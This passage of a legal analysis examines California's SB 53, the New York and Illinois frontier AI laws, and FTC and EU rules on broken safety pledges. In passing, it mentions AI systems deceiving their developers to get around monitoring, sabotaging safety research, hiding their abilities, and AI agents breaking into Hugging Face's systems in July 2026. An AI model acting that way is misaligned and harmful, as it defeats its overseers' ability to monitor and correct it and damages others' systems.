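The company must review its framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve either. The deadline seems to run from the change, so a company could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. A court might hold that the old text still applied in the meantime, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

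### Public reports, false statements and penalties

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It must send its risk assessments of purely internal use confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule.

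A separate clause bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The clause exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeated an unchecked claim might have acted in good faith but not reasonably. The exemption does not extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still breach that duty.

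Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, so ten missing safeguards on one model might be one violation or ten. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

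The whistleblower protections matter because evidence of a breach will often have to come from inside the company. A developer cannot legally punish an employee who works on critical safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe it occurred. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

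### Incident reports and the federal alternative

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also allows for a federal substitute:

1. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The document need not require reports to California itself.
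2. A developer that prefers the federal standard declares this to the Office.
3. As far as the developer meets that standard, it counts as meeting California's reporting duties.
4. If the developer falls short of the standard, it violates SB 53.

The last step is unusual because guidance documents are not normally binding. A developer that declares it will follow one is bound by it until it revokes the declaration, and California can enforce the document even if the federal agency that wrote it cannot. The option covers only incident reporting, so a developer cannot use it to avoid following its own framework.

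Few incidents count as critical under SB 53. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The gap became obvious in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident of that kind only if it injures someone, does catastrophic damage or involves this sort of deception. The bill's earlier text was broader, since the Assembly committee's list of amendments includes limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

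### The New York and Illinois laws

New York passed its RAISE Act in late 2025 and overhauled it in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that all three laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

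The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and checks. The figures for New York come from Eastgate Software and those for Illinois from Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million after repeat violations | $3 million per violation |
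| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The audit is the most important difference. Independent auditors in Illinois must confirm that a company complies with its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor can therefore catch a company skipping a test it promised to run, but has no basis for objecting if the company promised very little.

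Before the bill became law, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that nobody in Illinois or elsewhere had the infrastructure to conduct such audits credibly. That is a fair criticism of the first year or two, but few firms will train AI auditors until somebody has to hire them.

### The first disputed case: GPT-5.3-Codex

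In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

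The allegation is that OpenAI broke a California law that had required it since January to follow its own safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but did not appear to have those safeguards in place when it released the model.

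OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. That phrase came from the safety report published with the model, which OpenAI said was meant to clarify the framework's wording, which it called "ambiguous". The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this.

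The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's side in more detail. In the introduction to the safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

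The critics' reading seems more natural, since OpenAI had to add a condition to reach its own. But a judge would have little guidance, because SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. In contract cases, courts often resolve an ambiguity against whoever wrote the text. Doing the same here would give companies a reason to write clearly, whereas deferring to a company's own reading would reward vagueness. If the added condition changed what the framework meant, rather than only explaining its original meaning, OpenAI also had 30 days to publish the change and a justification.

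The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, who covers events up to March 2026, reports no penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and not lie about it.

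### If promises bind, will companies promise less?

The main objection to laws like SB 53 is that they punish companies that break firm promises but not companies that never promised anything. A lawyer at another AI company who read about this dispute might well advise deleting the sentence about safeguards.

Let *B* be what a firm promise is worth to the company each year, compared with a vague one, because it attracts customers and staff. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that the company breaks the promise and someone proves it, and *C* the cost if that happens. A company that cares only about money will make the firm promise if

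*B* > *p* × *C*.

The maximum penalty gives a first estimate of *C*. The table assumes a *p* of 10% and uses the Wall Street Journal's late November 2026 figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue. It includes the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also includes the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, although the EU fines companies for breaching the AI Act, not for breaking a promise as such.

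| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI takes to earn it in revenue | Expected cost (*p* × *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10½ minutes | $100,000 |
| Illinois, one violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $300,000 |
| Draft federal bill, 30 days | $30 million | 5¼ hours | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $150 million |

Under SB 53, a firm promise pays for itself if it is worth more than $100,000 a year to the developer, and one corporate customer could easily bring in that much. Even if the attorney general proved 20 violations, the threshold would be only $2 million a year. With a European-scale penalty, the threshold would be $150 million a year, and the developer would find it much harder to resist the lawyer's advice to delete the promise.

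Suppose a proven breach would lose a company $200 million in business on top of a $1 million fine under SB 53. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost is $20.1 million, and the fine accounts for only $100,000 of it. If the law does make companies more cautious, the more likely reason is that a court finding does more damage than a watchdog's accusation.

Now suppose the company has made the promise, and keeping it would delay a model and cost $50 million. A company that looked only at fines would break the promise under SB 53 even if it was certain to be caught, because the $1 million fine would be less than the cost of the delay. It would keep the promise under the European maximum, because a 10% chance of paying $1.5 billion costs $150 million on average. So a penalty large enough to make companies keep expensive promises will also make them careful about what they promise.

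That caution has some benefit. A company that expects to keep its word has a low *p*, so the penalty mostly discourages promises that companies doubt they will keep. The public benefits from learning which promises those are.

### How frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

The recorded changes only partly support the objection. Anthropic's case is the best evidence for it. The company had endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments. But according to Gallagher, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. This document defines levels of risk but doesn't tie binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, which the law does not require Anthropic to follow. The law's ban on misleading statements might still apply to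 that policy, because the ban covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the central commitment of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic relied on a different document to comply with SB 53, so fear of that law does not explain the change well. Anthropic staff gave other reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

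xAI failed to keep a safety promise before any law required it to. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, the company published a framework that set a clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

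In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the system still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the group came to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, Google had kept to the wording of its promise while avoiding the work it was meant to require.

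These accounts come from a campaign group that looks for failures, so they probably leave out revisions that made frameworks stricter. They still suggest that competition weakens promises whether or not the law enforces them. Only Anthropic's separate compliance document clearly fits the prediction that companies will promise less once a promise is legally binding. Critics of SB 53 should therefore compare it with actual voluntary promises, which were already easy to rewrite or ignore.

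### Minimum content and outside checks

Legislators can limit the problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework, so that no company can promise less. Gallagher's model is American accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a specialist non-profit, writes the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and companies do not choose the standards their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them.

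The opposing view is that nobody yet knows enough to write good minimum standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has said that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define best practice. This argument is more convincing for testing methods than for a basic duty such as having an outsider check the results.

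Outside checks raise *p*, the chance that someone proves a breach. But even if auditors raised it from 10% to 80%, the expected fine for one violation of SB 53 would be only $800,000. If the law sets no minimum content for the frameworks, checks give companies another reason to promise less. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest when a law combines outside checks with minimum content and a penalty large enough to matter to companies.

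*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a way of collecting evidence. Regulating too early could entrench bad rules, and waiting could leave people unprotected. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The second recommendation addresses the gap exposed in July. So far, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it gives no official the power to enter a company or test a model.

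Pressure for a stronger law grew after the July incident. OpenAI asked for one in August, two months after publishing a blueprint for federal regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint. In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would go well beyond SB 53. They include baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

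California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the two most prominent. AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, builds on SB 53 and, in Mowshowitz's view, brings it closer to what it should have been. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the leading companies, which would address the complaint that nobody verifies a framework from inside the company.

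SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is far more ambitious. Senator Josh Becker presented it with Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model for such research. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027. If it passes SB 27 in this form, the state will set the most important limits, and companies will not be able to loosen them by editing their own frameworks.

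### Could federal law override the states?

Where federal law preempts SB 53, the federal law applies instead. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits this one with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow AI legislation. It also notes that the order did not stop the three laws on safety frameworks.

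Congress could override those laws, and the effect would depend on what it put in their place. In March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. Frameworks would then become voluntary again. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June, would instead write much of the states' approach into federal law. Developers would still have to follow their frameworks and could face higher penalties.

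Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, presents the case for preemption, which is that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This argument has some force for AI law in general but less for these three statutes, which are similar enough that KPMG (2026) thinks they could become a national standard in practice. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the November elections, says that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto. White describes Congress as seemingly unable to compromise, so the state laws will probably remain the main American rules on safety frameworks for some time.

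### The sample pledge under SB 53

The hypothetical developer has pledged to get an outside cyber test before each release and publish the result. If the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, whether the pledge is binding depends mostly on where the company wrote it.

If a company's promise to hire an evaluator appears only on a general web page, the duty to comply does not apply to it. The attorney general could still act if the promise was misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk, for example because the company never intended to keep it.

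If the sentence is in the framework, the developer must have the test done. A court would probably read "releasing" to mean what the statute means by "deploy", which covers a preview for selected customers but not use inside the company. "Outside" would remain undefined. The promise to publish the result would go further than the statute, which requires only a summary.

A developer that skipped the test could not easily hide it, because the report it publishes on the day of release must disclose how far outsiders were involved. Lying in that report would be a second violation. The developer's best defence might be the narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers attacks that a model carries out without human oversight, so the developer could argue that a test of how well a model helps human hackers is unrelated, and that this part of the document was never legally part of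 its framework.

A better-advised developer would change the framework first, perhaps by replacing the pledge with "we use outside evaluators where our experts consider this useful". It could then release the model without the test and publish its justification within 30 days. Nobody could fine it for giving a poor reason. In Illinois, an auditor would later check its conduct against the new wording and would probably find that it had complied.

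If a criminal then used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not claim compensation under SB 53, but its lawyers could use the release report as evidence of negligence. The attorney general could recover up to $1 million for the state if the framework still contained the pledge of outside tests. A competitor whose framework never mentioned outside tests would owe nothing under SB 53 for releasing the same model.

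## Consumer-protection law and broken public promises

Consumer-protection law covers a company's public promises even where no statute on AI exists. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose safety pledge misleads consumers. States have very similar laws, and some have used them to sue OpenAI. The FTC has policed online privacy promises since 1998, mostly through settlements that impose years of supervision but no fine for a first violation. EU law has a specific rule on broken codes of conduct, but few cases seem to have relied on it.

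### The three elements of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without defining deception. The agency still uses the definition in the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress from which two commissioners dissented. It has three elements:

1. **A misleading claim.** There must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. A claim may be express or implied, and failing to perform a promised service can count. The FTC does not have to find an actual victim or prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.
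2. **A reasonable consumer.** The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the claim. A bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, because hardly anyone thinks it comes from Denmark. The overall impression matters most, so small print may not rescue a false headline.
3. **Materiality.** The claim must be likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety.

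Under Section 5, if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. This could matter in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called the wording of its safety framework ambiguous. Unlike SB 53, Section 5 puts the risk of unclear wording on the company if reasonable consumers would read the text as the critics did.

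### Where a safety pledge may fall short

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) argues that the commitments seven companies made at the White House that year are enforceable, though most commentators said they were not. The FTC can act on a false promise wherever a company makes it to consumers, including in a blog post. Senior executives had affirmed the commitments in public, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. Kelley Drye considers the promises to test models and report their limitations specific enough to enforce, but concedes that words such as "prioritizing" give the companies some leeway.

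The FTC probably wouldn't act against the vaguest statements. It generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and "we care deeply about safety" is close to puffery. But whether a claim counts as puffery depends on context. The FTC once rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other claims encouraged buyers to believe it.

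Statements of aspiration are harder to judge. "We intend to test every model" is false only if the company has no such intention. Similarly, the FTC can act on a stated opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold. Proving what a company intended or believed usually requires internal documents. The FTC might have a stronger case if it argued that the whole page gave the impression of a firm promise, for example because the statement appeared under the headline "How we test every model".

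A company may also sincerely make a promise and later drop it. If in January it promised outside tests and meant to run them, but dropped the plan in June, it did not lie in January. But anyone who subscribes in July because the promise is still on the website has been misled. The company can avoid this by correcting the page before then.

Privacy law puts one limit on such changes. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' data. It then rewrote its policy and rented out data collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair, which is a separate ground under Section 5. It covers practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, when the benefits do not outweigh the injury. A customer who paid an AI developer for a year in advance because of a safety pledge might make a similar argument if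 the developer dropped the pledge in the second month, but customers who signed up after that could not.

The most difficult objection is that consumers never read safety frameworks. The FTC does not have to prove that they do, but a company can try to rebut the presumption that its claim mattered to them. It might argue that it wrote a 40-page framework for regulators and researchers, and that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality. This argument is stronger for severe risks, because a promise about cyberattacks or biological weapons mainly protects people other than the customer. Some customers care about harm to others, as buyers of dolphin-safe tuna show. If the presumption failed, the FTC would need evidence that the promise mattered to customers, such as a reliable survey or proof that people paid more for the product with the promise.

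### The record on privacy promises

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, a website where people built free home pages. GeoCities had told members that it would not share optional details from its registration form, such as income and marital status, without permission. The FTC alleged that marketers received them anyway. Under a settlement announced in August 1998, GeoCities had to post a clear privacy notice and get parents' consent before collecting children's data. It denied the allegations and paid no fine.

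The Safe Harbor cases are a closer match for AI codes because they concern promises to follow somebody else's rules. EU law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. From 2000, American companies could receive such data if they voluntarily adopted the seven principles of the Safe Harbor Agreement and accepted that the FTC could act against them for breaking them. In January 2014, the FTC announced settlements with twelve companies that had let their annual certification lapse but still claimed to be members. The FTC did not allege that they had mishandled anybody's data, and none paid a fine.

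These cases were easy to prove because an official only had to compare a company's website with the list of members. The FTC far less often accused a member of breaking the principles themselves, though it did accuse Google, Facebook and Myspace. If the FTC took the same approach to AI, it would be more likely to catch a developer that falsely claimed to have signed a code than one that signed and then skipped the tests.

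Facebook's first FTC case involved several kinds of broken promise. In 2009 it had made friend lists and other information public, even though some users had set them to private. It had also claimed to check the security of certain "Verified Apps" when, according to the FTC, it gave them no more scrutiny than other apps. The order that settled the case, final in August 2012, required no payment. It banned further misrepresentations and required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. For 20 years, Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years.

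In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order, for instance by letting apps collect data about users' friends despite settings that seemed to prevent it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement as too lenient. According to Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove's *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019), even some sceptics of the FTC praised at least parts of it, while others called the fine tiny compared with Facebook's profits. That was an exaggeration, since $5 billion was nearly a quarter of Facebook's 2018 profit.

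The outside assessments were less impressive. PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. Like TÜV Rheinland in the breast implant case, PricewaterhouseCoopers had a defined task, was paid by the company it assessed, and missed the most important problem.

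### How settlements became a body of rules

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that the FTC's settlements work much like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Of the 154 privacy complaints they reviewed, only six had no accompanying settlement, and one had produced a judicial opinion. A settlement legally binds only the company that signs it, but privacy lawyers study each one to learn what the FTC will challenge next.

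The rules that emerged require more than keeping one's word. In 2002 the FTC acted against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality and then accidentally revealed personal information about 669 people in an email connected with its Prozac website. In its complaint, the FTC focused on the company's failure to train and supervise the responsible employee properly and its failure to test the email program first. A promise of confidentiality therefore came to include a promise of reasonable precautions. Later the FTC treated poor security as unfair even where a company had promised nothing. It could similarly come to interpret "we test our models rigorously" as a promise to follow certain minimum procedures.

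Critics doubt that settlements should count as law. A company may settle a weak case because fighting is expensive and settling usually doesn't require it to pay money or admit wrongdoing. No judge then tests the FTC's theory. One scholar quoted by Solove and Hartzog described the data security cases as "seemingly filed at random". Rybnicek and Wright's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), written while Wright was an FTC commissioner, calls for formal guidelines instead of the case-by-case method, though mainly in competition cases. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* supports the common-law ideal but argues that the FTC has not achieved it.

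The Wyndham hotel group refused to settle with the FTC, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could treat poor data security as unfair. LabMD, a medical laboratory, also refused to settle, and in 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against it because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order requiring an AI developer to "test adequately" might fail for the same reason.

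The other main criticism is that enforcing promises teaches companies to promise less. At first, the FTC had nothing to enforce against a company without a privacy policy. California largely closed that gap in 2004 by requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a policy and follow it, much as SB 53 now does with safety frameworks. But companies still chose most of the wording. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) analysed more than a million privacy policies and found that they had doubled in length over two decades and become harder to read. This is consistent with the criticism but doesn't prove it, because long policies are not necessarily vague and new privacy laws also required companies to disclose more. Opaque wording also doesn't always protect a company. Kelley Drye points out that the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over such policies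 based on the overall impression they give.

### What a broken promise costs

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can order the company to stop. More than half of the orders that Solove and Hartzog reviewed had requirements lasting 20 years. The maximum penalty for violating an order was $16,000 per violation when they wrote and is now more than $50,000. A practice that affects millions of users can involve a very large number of violations.

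| Company | Fine with the first order | Fine for breaking it | Fine as a share of the previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None (2011) | $22.5 million (2012) | 0.06% |
| Facebook | None (2012) | $5 billion (2019) | 9% |
| Twitter | None (2011) | $150 million (2022) | 3% |

Google's fine, equal to about five hours of its revenue, is also a precedent for voluntary codes. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its tracking cookies, then bypassed those settings. The FTC alleged that Google had also misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry group's code.

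Congress has given the FTC a way to fine first offenders, but it is little help with broken public promises. A company can face a penalty if it knowingly does something the FTC has already found deceptive in a case against someone else, but that case must have ended in a contested order, not a settlement. Because the FTC has relied on settlements, it has many informal rules but few that could support a fine.

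It has also become harder for the FTC to win refunds for consumers. Since the 1980s the agency had argued that its power to seek a "permanent injunction" under section 13(b) of the FTC Act also let it recover consumers' money, and the lower courts agreed. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (April 2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) did not give the FTC that power. The decision overturned a $1.27 billion award.

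The FTC can still obtain refunds under section 19, but for most deceptive practices it must first win an administrative case begun within three years of the practice. It must then sue within a year of the final order and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies may also agree to pay in a settlement. For a broken AI safety pledge, the refund would be hard to calculate. Many users pay nothing, and a subscriber who got a useful chatbot for $20 a month would struggle to say how much of that price was for the promise.

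Investors sometimes recover far more. Under American securities law they must usually prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that they lost money because of it. Before an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010, Massey Energy had assured investors that it put safety first. It later settled their claim for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. But in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had broken, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". An AI developer would therefore run a greater risk by falsely telling investors that it had run a test than by praising its safety culture. Investors would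 have no claim even over a clear lie if the share price did not fall when the truth came out.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI developer's broken safety pledge. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the agency's earlier AI cases concerned deceptive claims by companies marketing AI tools. For example, the FTC issued a final order in January 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". In December 2025 the agency set aside a settlement order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

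The FTC's main new initiative on AI concerns political bias. In July 2026 it published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which President Trump had requested in Executive Order 14365. Both sitting commissioners voted for it, according to the FTC (2026). The agency took comments until 31 July and seems not to have adopted a final version.

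According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC reasons that AI companies have promised, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for accurate and objective answers. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore deceive its users, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally do not raise the same concern. A company can protect itself by disclosing the other goal prominently, but disclosure in its terms of service is not enough. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such steering, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example.

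Organisations that rarely agree oppose the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's joint *Comments* (2026) argues that a language model has no neutral version for a developer to restore. Developers have to choose which answers to reward before a model becomes useful, and the three groups consider those choices protected speech. They compare the proposal to the FTC ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly objects that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

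Consumer groups mainly defend the state laws. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the idea that removing bias from a system deceives anyone. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that obeying a state law is not deceptive and that only Congress, not an agency's policy statement, can override such laws.

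The International Center for Law & Economics would prefer uniform federal rules to differing state laws, but it too finds the FTC's legal argument weak. It knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with the FTC Act. It also doubts that the companies promised what the FTC says they did. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and a slogan such as Grok's "truth-seeking" is probably puffery.

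These objections are persuasive, but they don't rule out a case about a safety pledge. An official can decide whether an outside test took place by checking what the company did, without having to judge speech, as they would to decide whether a chatbot's answer on a political subject is accurate. ICLE accepts that the FTC may investigate whether companies honour their "concrete representations", and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that it can police marketing claims. If the FTC can find an implied promise of objectivity in general advertising, an express promise to run a test should be a much easier case.

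EPIC says that all seven companies that made the first White House commitments failed to keep them, so it thinks there would be plenty to investigate. Wang and colleagues' scores cannot confirm this because they are based only on public documents, but the FTC has the power to demand unpublished ones.

### The EU rule on broken codes

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 deals with voluntary codes directly. Under Article 6(2)(b), a company misleads consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if:

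- it has undertaken to be bound by the code;
- it says so in its advertising or other dealings with consumers;
- the commitment is firm and verifiable, and not merely aspirational;
- the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

British guidance from 2008, when the directive still applied in the UK, gives the example of a company that displays a code's logo on its product. The code's members promise not to use hardwood from unsustainable sources, but the product contains wood from an endangered rainforest.

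The directive defines a code as a set of rules that traders agree to be bound by but that the law does not impose. It is doubtful whether this definition covers a safety framework that one company writes for itself. Such a company could still break Article 6(1), which bans traders from misleading consumers about the extent of their commitments. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always illegal, even if the claim affects no one's decisions.

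Cases under Article 6(2)(b) are hard to find, and the Court of Justice does not seem to have interpreted it. The nearest well-known example is from Germany, where a consumer organisation in Hamburg sued the supermarket chain Lidl in April 2010. Lidl had advertised fair working conditions at its suppliers and its membership of an industry scheme with a code on the subject, but textile workers in Bangladesh had described excessive hours and wage deductions in interviews. Lidl withdrew the advertising within weeks, so no court ruled on the case. In France, an investigating judge charged Samsung's local subsidiary in 2019 over ethical commitments on its website, but an appeal court annulled the charge on procedural grounds.

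Cases are probably scarce partly because the conditions are easy to avoid. A company can sign a code without advertising it, or the drafters can write "members will endeavour to". A breach of the general ban on misleading statements is also easier to prove.

EU law is now stricter about environmental promises. Since 27 September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance has needed a detailed, public plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress. A similar rule for AI would stop developers from advertising a safety pledge without such a plan and independent checks, but it would not affect developers that never advertise their pledges.

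### The sample pledge under both tests

The hypothetical developer promises on its website to have an outside party test each model for dangerous cyber capability before release, and to publish the result. Suppose it releases a model without the test and leaves the promise online.

In the United States, the first element of deception is clearly present, because the developer made an express promise and has not kept it. The second is also fairly easy to establish, because a reasonable consumer would expect an "outside" tester to be independent, though the developer might argue that a subsidiary that had tested the model counted.

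Materiality would be the main dispute. The FTC would presume that an express promise about safety mattered to customers. The developer would answer that the test protects hospitals and power companies from criminals, and that its subscribers would have paid the same without the test. Testimony from a bank that had asked about the test before signing a contract would be very useful to the FTC.

If the FTC won, the developer would probably pay nothing at first. But an order might ban it for 20 years from misrepresenting its safety tests, and require regular outside assessments. If it later claimed to have run a test that it hadn't, it could face a large fine. It could still drop the pledge openly and stop testing, unless the order required testing. Where SB 53's ban on false statements applies, even a first offence can bring a fine.

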